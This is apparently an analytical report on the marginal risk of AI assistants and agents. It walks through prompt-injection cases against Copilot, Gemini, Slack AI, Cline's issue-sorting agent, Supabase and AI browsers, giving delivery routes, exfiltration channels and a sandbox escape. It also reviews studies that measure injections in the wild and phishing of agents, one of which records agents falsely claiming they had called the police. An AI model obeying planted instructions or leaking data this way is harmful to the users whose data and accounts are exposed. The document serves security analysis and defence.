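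In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) classes EchoLeak mainly as "capability abuse" because it used access that Copilot already had. Checking only Copilot's permissions would have revealed nothing wrong until the data left. But the attacker, a stranger who could send the company mail, became able to receive its confidential material. Premise 3 of the argument from equivalent access, that the attacker could already get the same things by other means, is false here.

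### Two scores for the same flaw

Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists that score as critical. The breakdown in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the attacker needed no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft also marked the "scope" as changed, which means that the damage extended beyond the flawed component to something under a different authority.

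Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives a second score, 7.5, which treats the scope as unchanged and assumes no tampering with data. Changing the scope alone would raise it to 8.6, so more than half of the gap between the scores depends on whether the attack crossed a boundary. Either answer is defensible under the scoring rules, because they concern components, and Copilot was already allowed to read the data. For marginal risk, the relevant boundary is between the stranger and the company, and the attack clearly crossed it.

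Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished them in May 2025, before the attack became public. The repairs were made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that the changes included removing some links and images from outside content and adding options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. However, an assistant that ignores mail from outside the company is of little help to someone who deals with customers.

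### ReLeak

Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought its parent company, Aim Security, in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, the group published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel to EchoLeak.

All three attacks began with an email that the victim never had to open. When the victim next asked Copilot an ordinary work question, it fetched the email and followed the instructions in it (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Microsoft's protections against prompt injection stopped none of the three. As with EchoLeak, Copilot read confidential material that the user already had permission to see, according to Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*. The attacks got the data out in different ways.

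- **Images (CVE-2026-124115).** Copilot put the data into the address of an image, and Microsoft's Bing service carried it to the attacker's server when the browser loaded the image. Microsoft fixed this on 15 November.
- **Generated files (CVE-2026-124132).** Copilot saved an office document or PDF containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link. In tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the document. Microsoft fixed this on 11 November.
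- **Code (CVE-2026-78501).** Copilot can run short programs in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network connection. The researchers broke that isolation, and a program sent the data straight out. Microsoft fixed this on 17 September and rated it 8.6, up from 7.4 at first.

Copilot could do more in 2026 than when Aim Labs first attacked it, and Faisal notes that each new ability gave data another route out. Microsoft had closed the routes that EchoLeak used, but Copilot still sometimes treated a stranger's text as part of its task. This limits the practical value of Thacker's advice to treat the faulty permission as the bug. The advice produces good repairs, and Microsoft did repair each route separately, but such repairs reduce a stranger's access for long only if the company closes routes faster than it adds them. The Cato team concluded that "too little progress has been made."

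Antipov adds that AI agents, directed by the researchers, helped find the flaws by writing test cases, studying Copilot's refusals and adjusting the next attempt. Criminals can automate the same work, so finding a new route probably takes an attacker less effort than it did in early 2025.

Microsoft received the reports between 29 July and 20 August, so at least one of the three routes was open throughout the 109 days from the first report to the last fix. Microsoft again made the fixes on its own servers, and Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

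SearchLeak, another attack on Copilot, became public in June 2026. It sent data out by a route similar to ReLeak's images, but the victim had to click once. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 for severity because of that click, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 on the view that no user action was needed. The click makes the attack more like phishing, but a phishing link normally leads to a page where the victim must still be tricked into giving up a password, while SearchLeak needed only the click to steal emails, security codes and confidential files.

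### A document that lets its author ask questions

Someone who shares a document starts with about as much access as someone who sends an email. Documents can contain macros, which are small programs, but Microsoft Office has blocked macros in files from the internet by default since 2022. So someone who shares a document can usually do little more than choose what the reader sees.

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack that begins when a user asks Copilot about a malicious document. The document gives the attacker a live connection to the user's chat, so the attacker can send Copilot further prompts, read the replies and decide what to ask next. In the demonstration, the attacker used this connection to read the user's Microsoft 365 data one prompt at a time. Lahav, a researcher at the data security company Rubrik, calls this kind of attack "remote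 prompt execution", by analogy with running code on someone else's machine.

An EchoLeak attacker wrote one set of instructions in advance and received whatever they produced. With ChatMate, the document's author could use each reply to choose the next request. If one reply revealed that the company was negotiating a merger, the author could ask for the terms in the next. This is close to literally handing the attacker the agent's tools, which David C suggests imagining to estimate the worst case. However, ChatMate required more from the victim than EchoLeak or ReLeak. The user had to ask Copilot about that particular document, so the author needed a document that somebody would want to ask about.

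Calendar invitations can work in the same way, and they can do harm other than leaking data. In the 2025 study *Invitation Is All You Need*, researchers planted instructions in invitations to users of Google's Gemini assistant. Previously, an invitation let its sender add an entry to someone's calendar. With the planted instructions, the sender could also operate devices in the user's home when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. McHugh mentions this case along with surveillance through the video service Zoom, and points out that the assistant's other permissions let the attack reach well beyond the calendar. Google added defences after the researchers reported their findings.

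This changes the baseline for the home as well as for the data. A burglar can already force a window, and a stranger who gets the assistant to open the shutters from another country can seldom climb through. The attack may therefore add little risk unless the sender is nearby or the assistant controls something dangerous in itself, such as heating equipment.

### A colleague who can post but not read

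An insider already has more access than a stranger, so an attack adds risk only if it gives the insider something beyond that access. Slack, a workplace messaging service, is a good test because all members can read public channels, but only the people in a private channel can read it. Slack AI answers a member's questions using everything that member can read, both public and private.

In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor reported that a workspace member could use Slack AI to obtain a secret from a private channel they could not read. The attacker posted instructions in a public channel that nobody else had joined, where colleagues were unlikely to notice them. A colleague then asked Slack AI for an access key stored in a private channel. The answer contained a link with the key in its address, and clicking the link sent the key to the attacker. Slack AI did not cite the attacker's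 post as a source.

Slack first responded that members can search all public channels and that this was intended behaviour. That was accurate and explains how the post influenced the AI's answer, but the complaint was about the private key. The attacker could at first post and read public channels, and ended up with the contents of a private one, which the intended behaviour of public channels doesn't cover. Each step looked acceptable on its own because the colleague was allowed to read both the post and the key. Together, the two steps would also count as privilege escalation under Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's definition if the attacker had no permission to send the key out.

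PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August. Slack then investigated, deployed a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It said the problem could, in limited circumstances, let someone with an account in the same workspace phish other users for certain data.

Slack reasonably called the attack phishing, and McHugh also lists it among the cases in which the victim completes the theft by clicking. A dishonest colleague could already send a direct message pretending to need the key, and this might work because people trust their colleagues. The attack through Slack AI improved on that by putting the link in an answer to the victim's own question, which is much less suspicious than an unexpected message, and by not requiring the victim to type or paste the key anywhere.

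However, far fewer people could try the Slack attack, because it needed an account in the company's workspace, whereas anyone with an employee's email address could try EchoLeak. An employee caught misusing their account can also lose their job. The added risk is probably largest in workspaces that include contractors or staff of other firms, who have less to lose and whom the company knows less well.

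### The author's access before and after

The table sets out the same comparison for each case.

| Case | Author's access before | What the assistant could use | What the author gained | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Send an email | User's mail, files and chats; images in answers | Data that Copilot had gathered | Ask a work question |
| ReLeak | Send an email | The same, plus generated files and a code sandbox | Data that Copilot had gathered, by three routes | Ask a work question |
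| ChatMate | Share a document | User's Microsoft 365 data | A live connection for asking questions | Ask about the document |
| Gemini invitations | Send an invitation | Calendar, home devices, Zoom | Control of some of the user's devices | Ask about the calendar |
| Slack AI | Post in and read public channels | Everything the user could read | A secret from a private channel | Ask for the secret, then click |

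In every row, the attack gave the attacker something they didn't already have, so it added risk whether or not going through the assistant was also quicker or harder to detect. As the last column shows, every attack also needed the user to ask the assistant something, so someone who never used Copilot would have been safe from EchoLeak. That condition protects fewer people as more of them use assistants all day or let them go through new mail without being asked.

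### Whether demonstrations count

Researchers, not criminals, carried out all of these attacks, and no one has identified a victim. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and ReLeak before the public heard of them. A sceptic might conclude that nobody was harmed and that the assistants therefore added no risk.

Premise 3 is a claim about what attackers are able to do, so one demonstration is enough to refute it. An email that gets a confidential file out of a company proves that its sender could do so, whoever the sender was. It does not show how many other people have sent such emails. Headlines can blur the difference between a demonstration and actual attacks. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, announced a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", although Cato had described research and reported no victims.

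Security databases record whether an attack has been used separately from how easily it could be used. In the EchoLeak record reproduced in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), assessors marked exploitation as "none" but marked the attack as automatable, meaning that an attacker could readily repeat it against many targets. Microsoft's advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), also lists "No" under "Exploited". CVSS scores don't measure how often attacks happen. A base score of 9.3 reflects how bad an attack would be and how easy it is to carry out.

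A statement that an attack had no victims is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who could check. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker obtained user data through EchoLeak. Microsoft runs the servers through which the stolen data would have passed, so it was better placed than anyone to check, though it also had an obvious interest in the answer. Cato's statement that ReLeak had no known victims is weaker evidence because Cato cannot see inside other companies' Copilot sessions. Such statements are particularly weak for attacks whose victims would have noticed nothing.

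The researchers have a commercial interest too, because Aim Labs developed a product to block attacks of this kind and Ravia's report promotes it. The report describes "incredible opportunities" for extortion but gives no figure for how often the email got past the filter, reached the model and produced a leak. There is less reason to doubt that the flaw exists, since Microsoft acknowledged it and rated it critical.

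Forecasts of exploitation can also mislead. The exploitDog page lists an estimate of about 0.65% for EchoLeak from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which forecasts the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its servers, so the actual chance in that period was close to zero. The estimate is no better as a guide to the months before the fix, when the attack worked and hardly anyone knew about it.

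Patching ends the risk from one route, but a company deciding whether to use Copilot also has to consider routes that nobody has reported yet. Researchers published at least six ways of getting data out of Copilot between June 2025 and December 2026, and there are probably more. The problem also extends beyond Microsoft. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products, and expects them wherever a system combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out.

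The lack of known victims is still evidence that these attacks have been rare. EchoLeak was open for at least four months, and the ReLeak routes for about as long in total, on a product with very many business customers, yet nobody has reported a theft. Heavy use by criminals would probably have left some trace. Criminals may not have needed these attacks while ordinary phishing paid well enough. In that case, the attacks could quickly become more common without any change in the assistants. Some criminals have begun to write emails aimed at assistants as well as people.

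## Web pages, support tickets and public issues

Emails are addressed to particular people, but many organisations also invite text from strangers through support forms and public bug trackers, and anyone can put up a web page. AI agents now read much of this text, often as soon as it arrives and with nobody watching.

### Cline's issue tracker

Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers install in a code editor or run from a terminal. Anyone with a GitHub account can report a bug or make a request by opening a public issue on the project's GitHub page. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an automated workflow in which Claude read each new issue, sorted it and wrote a first response. Claude did this on a build server, where the developers had allowed it to run shell commands.

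The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the workflow inserted each issue's title directly into Claude's instructions, so a stranger could write a title that got Claude to run a program the stranger chose. Khan tested this on a copy of the project with Claude Opus 4.5, and it worked every time.

The sorting job had little access of its own. It could read the project's public code and write to issues, and its only valuable secret was a key for using Anthropic's models. But it shared a store of reusable files with another job, which published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could plant files in that store and, once the nightly job loaded them, take that job's publishing keys, which also worked for Cline's ordinary releases. Cline had recently celebrated five million installations, and many programmers let their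 copies update automatically.

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026. He followed up by email and with a message to Cline's chief executive, got no useful answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and started replacing its keys. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that they had Cline's publishing keys and that the keys still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced all the keys.

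Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that somebody had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an intruder used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that programmers and automated systems had downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times by then.

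### What is known about the stolen token

Cline confirms that its workflow had the weakness Khan described, and that the weakness opened a path to the publishing keys. It also compared its releases from 21 December to 17 February with its own records and source code, and found no other unauthorised version. It reports that nobody accessed user data.

Cline has not explained how the intruder got the token, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. The best evidence comes from Khan, who found that Cline's nightly job failed several times between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested somebody had tampered with the stored files. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Someone who got into the build system by another route could have left the same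 traces.

Some later accounts drop this uncertainty. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a blog post that treats the issue title as the established cause. The headline also counts 4,000 downloads as 4,000 machines, although one machine can download a package several times. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) is more careful and says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the agent.

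The agent is still the most likely explanation. The weakness had been open for almost six weeks when the nightly job began to fail, and other researchers had already described the same kind of mistake in public. Even without the later theft, there is enough evidence to show that premise 3 of the argument from equivalent access was false. Khan's test showed that a stranger could get code execution from an issue title, and Cline has confirmed the rest of the path.

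The harm is harder to judge. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the official advisory, rates the severity of the unauthorised release as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Likhith thinks OpenClaw made a dangerous payload, since it keeps running in the background with broad permissions even after the user removes Cline. The rating describes what the intruder chose to publish, but an estimate of the agent's marginal risk has to include what someone with the same keys could have published. SafeDep points out that the same mechanism could have delivered a password stealer like the one in the malicious versions of Nx.

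The final step also depended on an ordinary mistake. If Cline had deleted the right token, the intruder could not have published anything on 17 February. If the intruder got in through the agent, fixing either the agent's weakness or the token mistake would have prevented the release.

### Who can start the agent

The tool that Cline used to run Claude has a setting that controls who can start the agent without write access to the project, meaning permission to change its code. Cline had set it to allow everyone.

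If Cline had let only people with write access trigger the agent, taking control of it through an issue title would have given them little they didn't already have. They can already change the project's code and, on many projects, the automated jobs that build it. It might still have helped them, because they could reach the publishing keys through the agent without the maintainer's approval that Cline required for ordinary releases. But there are few such people, the maintainers know who they are, and they would be risking their position.

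Because the setting was open to everyone, an attacker needed only a GitHub account to run code on the build server. Cline concludes that giving a model shell access while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Khan writes that before such agents, attackers generally had to reach a build system by contributing code, compromising a maintainer or exploiting a badly configured workflow. All of these take more effort than opening an issue.

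The setting controls who can start the agent, but not whose text the agent reads. If a maintainer asks the agent to summarise the week's issues, it still reads what strangers wrote. Restricting the setting would therefore have made an attack slower and less certain, but still possible. The attacker would have had to wait for someone else to start the agent, much as EchoLeak's sender had to wait for an employee to ask Copilot a question.

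Limiting the agent's tools is a more dependable remedy. An agent that can only read issues and add labels can do little worse than mislabel an issue, even if a stranger controls it completely. Khan recommended removing the shell and the ability to edit files. Cline removed the agent and says any replacement will be read-only, with no shell access.

### A support ticket that reached the database

Supabase provides databases for app developers. In the summer of 2025, a team called General Analysis showed how a customer of an app built on Supabase could use a support ticket to read other people's private data. In the scenario Willison (2025) describes, a developer uses Cursor, a coding agent connected to the app's whole database. The developer asks it to list the latest tickets, and one of them contains planted instructions.

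Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out what each party could do.

| Party | Access to the database |
|---|---|
| Customer | Can create a ticket and add messages to it |
| Human support worker | Can read and answer tickets, but not open sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent | Can read and change every table |

The planted instructions got the agent to read private data and write it into the ticket, where the customer could see it. Without the agent, the customer would have had to persuade a member of staff to hand over the data. A support worker could not have done so even if persuaded, because the app's designers had limited what support workers could open. The developer asked the agent to do a support worker's job but gave it a key that was exempt from those limits.

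Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) accepts that connecting an agent to a live database without extra safeguards can leak data, but denies that the connection bypasses row-level security, the rules that determine which rows each user can see. It says those rules stay in force, although an agent may operate with higher privileges, as this one did. That is accurate, but it doesn't reduce the risk, because the rules that would have blocked the customer's own request for the data did not apply to the agent that made the request for the customer.

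Supabase also says that no customer has reported losing data this way. One reason may be that Cursor normally asks the user to approve each use of a tool, so an attentive developer could notice a query about private data in the middle of a routine list of tickets. But Supabase warns that people get tired of approving requests. The added risk is greatest for developers who have told the agent to stop asking.

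Supabase had also wrapped database query results in warnings to the model, tested this approach on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These protections reduced the risk but did not remove it. A read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing into the ticket, but the agent could still reveal private data in its answers. Supabase still considers injection the main concern in that mode.

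Its strongest advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live records of real customers. A stranger who takes over an agent connected to a test database has nothing valuable to steal. This works for developers building an app, but an agent that answers customers needs real tickets. A company could give such an agent the same access as the human support worker. A malicious ticket might still expose other people's tickets, but not the sensitive tables.

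### How browsers keep websites apart

Someone browsing the web may have their bank open in one tab and a stranger's blog in another. The blog can contain scripts, small programs that the browser runs automatically. The same-origin policy, a basic rule of browser security, prevents those scripts from reading the bank's page.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define the origin of a page *w* by three parts of its address:

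o(*w*) = (scheme, host name, port)

A page's origin consists of a scheme, usually http or https; a host name, which identifies the website; and a port, a numbered channel on the server. The browser lets a script on one page read data from another only if all three parts match. The http and https versions of a page therefore have different origins, even if the same company runs both.

The policy restricts scripts, but users can still copy their bank balance and paste it into a comment on the blog, because browsers are designed on the assumption that users do this intentionally.

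An AI browser includes an agent that can read pages, click and type while logged in as the user. The policy still restricts scripts, but the agent can read the bank's page and type what it read into the blog. Wang and colleagues compare planted text to a script when the agent obeys it. The browser does not check the text as it would a script, because the agent's clicks and typing look like the user's own.

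Before AI browsers, a stranger who controlled only the blog had to find a flaw in the browser or the bank's website, or trick the user into handing over the data. With an AI browser, tricking the model may be enough. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports that, in several of these browsers, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. In early 2026 tests, the researchers stole data from one site through another in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. They found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet would also allow the theft if an injection succeeded.

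Wang and colleagues measured how often planted instructions led an agent to leak private information. In each test, the agent first did a task that involved private information on a made-up page for a bank, pharmacy or similar service. It then did a task on a second page, such as an imitation of Reddit, where the researchers had planted the instructions. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted information on the second page. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the information in 99 of 150 runs.

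That figure shows that the browser's enforcement of the policy did not stop the agent from carrying data between sites. It does not mean that two-thirds of malicious pages would succeed against an ordinary user, because the researchers made sure that the agent had just handled the information the attacker wanted, and there are now newer models.

Data can also pass from one site to another without an attacker. When a page displayed part of another site in a frame and the user asked the open-source browser BrowserOS to write a summary of the page in a text box, the browser copied the other site's data into the box every time. The researchers saw no such leaks when it visited the two pages separately, with no planted text.

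As a defence, they added a system to BrowserOS that labels data with its origin and keeps the label when the model rewrites the data. Before the agent writes the data to a page with a different origin, the browser asks the user for approval. This eliminated the leaks in their tests and slowed the browser by about 2% to 6%. Like Conflux, the system relies on records of where information came from, but it also relies on users reading an additional prompt.

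Some attacks don't copy anything between pages, so a check on copied data might miss them. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize a work page. A note planted on the page leads the agent to a consent screen on another site, where it approves access that the user never mentioned. Approvals like this often last until somebody revokes them.

### Comet and the one-time password

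In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib published an attack on the AI browser Comet in *Agentic Browser Security*. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. In their demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit post that contained hidden instructions. Comet followed them, found a one-time password in the user's Gmail account and disclosed it. Services send these short codes to check that the right person is logging in, so an attacker who gets one may be able to take over an account.

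Comet had not separated the page's text from the user's request, according to Brave's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes.

Anyone can post on Reddit. Before Comet, an attacker could post a request for readers' login codes, but few readers would have sent them. The same-origin policy prevents even Reddit's own code from reading a visitor's Gmail, but in Comet, an attacker could read it through a single Reddit post.

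Perplexity responded quickly, but its first repair was incomplete. According to ToolsLib, Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity made a change two days later. By 13 August the flaw seemed to be fixed. Brave published its findings a week later, then found that the problem remained. Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data, according to Particle News' *Brave says Perplexity's Comet still vulnerable to prompt injection after patch*. Brave had a commercial reason to publicise a rival's flaw, since it was developing its own browsing agent. But the two companies seem to have agreed that the attack had been possible and disagreed only about whether the repair worked.

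Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas. The ones it adopted evidently weren't enough, because the University of Washington researchers later stole data from Atlas.

*Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a minimal failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email, banking or a company's software. This standard is too strict as a test of marginal risk, because people without agents also lose passwords to phishing. But a public post can reach many agents with no extra work. If 10,000 people asked their browsers to summarise the same post, and the attack worked on only 0.1% of them, the attacker would get ten login codes.

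### How often people plant instructions

*AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, describes Google's search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Google searched for familiar phrases, used Gemini to work out what the text was for, and had people check the results. Most of the instructions were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise the page, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away.

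A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete files. These attempts were mostly crude and looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. It also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

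*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages in about half of Common Crawl's archive for October 2025, or about one page in 124,000. The websites' own operators had placed 81% of them. Only 1.8% were in comments and other posts by users, the route used against Comet. The most widespread type of instruction was to return random numbers. That could spoil the work of a company collecting text from the site, but it wouldn't give the instruction's author access to anybody's mailbox.

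Researchers at the security company Forcepoint were more pessimistic. They found the same injection templates on several unrelated sites, which they said suggested "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation", according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates making up 95% of all cases. But some of the reused instructions were harmless, such as requests for a story, and people copy jokes from one another too, so reuse alone is weak evidence of organised crime.

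In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments, mostly from between August 2025 and September 2026. They looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives in full. After checking the candidates by hand, they found 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. From June to September 2026, the period they covered most completely, the number of attacks showed no clear trend. Hidden text addressed to AI systems for any purpose more than doubled as a share of new items, mainly because projects were using it to coordinate their own agents.

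The average rate is a poor guide to the risk for any particular project, because attackers choose their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, including four on Google's Gemini CLI. More than half of the attacks addressed a specific agent that the project ran, usually one that sorted new issues, as Cline's did. Nine mentioned that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the project's workflow first. The most common aim was to steal secrets such as access tokens.

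The attack rate is therefore likely to be far higher than one in 3.3 million for a project that lets a well-known agent read every new issue. Small projects also attract a few attacks. The owner of one Discord game had a coding agent build features that players requested, and one player's request included a hidden bonus of a million points for that player.

Some of the attackers may have been researchers, because six of the attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack has worked. Nakibly and Babo count these attacks anyway, because the services can receive real secrets and the project can't tell who is collecting them.

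Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks against five models, using harmless imitation tools. Four of the models never carried out the planted instructions. The smallest and fastest, GPT-5.6 Luna, followed eight of them at least in part. Most of the eight were aimed at issue-sorting agents, and a cheap, fast model is the obvious choice for an agent that runs on every new issue. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the stronger models, returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, which blocked the attacks but also left the issues unsorted.

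All of these counts miss some attacks. Google and Khodayari's group searched for known phrases, so they would probably have missed an injection worded like ordinary business text, as EchoLeak's email was. Nakibly and Babo avoided that problem by searching for signs of concealment, but their method misses instructions in plain view, such as those in the issue title that Khan tested on the copy of Cline.

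Planted instructions also tend to stay online. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Only one of the targeted projects had itself removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates can still read it.

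## Choosing what to compare with

Two people can agree on every detail of an attack on the mail assistant and still disagree about how much risk the assistant adds. One may be comparing the assistant with an employee who checks every message carefully. The other may be comparing it with real accounts staff, who check less carefully late on a Friday, or with last year's version of the assistant, which already had most of the same permissions. A claim about marginal risk is no more reliable than its baseline, which people making such claims often don't state.

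### Six steps from the debate about open models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for making these comparisons explicit. The procedure is for open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. Debate about these models had stalled over what to compare them with. Some researchers showed that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while others replied that the same information was already on the internet.

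The procedure has six steps, which work for the mail assistant with little change.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here, a stranger who knows the user's address writes an email that gets the assistant to send out a contract. Malware that operates the assistant is a separate threat and needs its own analysis.
2. Describe the existing risk. Without the assistant, the stranger could ask the user for the contract, or send a link to a fake login page and perhaps get the whole mailbox.
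3. Describe the existing defences. The company has a spam filter and employees who might phone a colleague about an odd request. The phone call helps only if a person reads the message before anything happens.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The assistant may duplicate a risk that the company already has, create one that existing defences can handle, or create one that they can't. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. A filter that looks for ways of tricking people may still miss text meant for an assistant.
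5. Consider how easily the company could defend itself. It could require the user's approval for any message to a new recipient, which would make the assistant slower to use.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. An estimate might assume that most criminals will keep writing for human readers, or that the assistant will never get access to the company's bank account.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded that none of the six showed an increase in risk on its own, not that the studies were wrong. By the same standard, a company that dismisses a report about its agent without describing the existing risk and defences hasn't shown that the agent adds no risk.

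The sixth step has already proved useful for one of their examples. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but said this depended on two assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The advances that made Google's 2023 bounty criteria outdated are relevant to this judgement too, and anyone who still relies on it knows which assumptions to check.

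Some developers have since included marginal risk in the rules they propose for themselves. In November 2026, Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) for deciding how to release such models. It recommends the most intensive testing for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, and lighter checks for one well below them. A model that only reproduces what people can already get easily elsewhere adds little risk.

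Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. They also warn that a comparison made at release can become outdated because others can modify an open model afterwards. They want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change, including a change in the tools a model can use.

Research on agents has a similar gap. Benchmarks usually report how often an attack fools the agent, but few report how often a comparable attack would fool the person whose work the agent is doing.

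### The person who would have read the email

How likely people are to fall for phishing depends heavily on how good it is. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, a 2026 journal paper, found in a test on 101 people that 12% clicked a link in generic scam emails, compared with 54% for both emails by human experts and personalised emails that an AI system produced without help.

BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing* reports a smaller effect in a much larger experiment, with 7,741 participants. Personalised AI-written emails, which cost about $0.03 each, got 2.4 times as many clicks as generic ones. Emails that people wrote by hand did best. The participants had received security training and knew they were in a study, so ordinary employees might click more often.

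Rates from workplace tests are usually lower. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a 12-month programme of simulated phishing in which the monthly failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, but at least 35.5% of employees failed at least once during the year. The improvement may not transfer to other companies. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, cites a controlled study of 12,511 employees in which training made no significant difference.

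These results also show that a baseline without the assistant still includes AI. The company can remove the assistant, but criminals will still have models that write convincing emails for a few cents. As those emails improve, the human baseline gets worse, and the assistant's marginal risk may shrink even though the assistant is no safer than before.

Agents can do much better than people on familiar phishing. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave six agents phishing emails from public collections, and all six handled every email safely. They then used a program that wrote phishing emails and revised its own instructions based on how each agent responded. Four of the six agents were much more susceptible to these emails, while the results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed little. In a test of nine other agents, four detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails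 and complied with more than 45% of the requests.

The emails that worked best on agents appeared to continue a task already under way, such as a colleague's request for one last detail before a software change. The agents spotted appeals to authority and urgency more easily. Tan and colleagues tested small batches of emails and scored the agents' chosen actions and draft replies. A failure in their benchmark is therefore closer to a completed fraud than a click on a link is, although no real information left a mailbox.

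Agents have more trouble when the fraud unfolds over a conversation. In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a model posed as a trusted contact or an official and tried to get an agent to transfer money or reveal credentials. On the Chinese-language tasks, the fraud's success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. No model checked even a third of the claims it could have verified. Some agents falsely told the fraudster that they had called the police.

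Configuration can matter as much as the choice of model. When He and colleagues added safety instructions to an agent running GPT-5.4, the fraudster's success rate fell from 18.1% to 0.6%. But when the fraudster also used prompt injection, the agent with those instructions failed 45% of the time. Litvak found an even wider range with GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model. It let through under 1% of phishing emails when its standing instructions emphasised security and 97% when they emphasised efficiency.

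Comparing a single rate for people with a single rate for agents would therefore be misleading. The people in these studies clicked links, while the agents disclosed data or moved money, and nobody gave both groups the same emails. The closest thing to a direct comparison is research on dark patterns, web designs that steer visitors into choices they did not intend, such as accepting an extra charge that is hard to decline.

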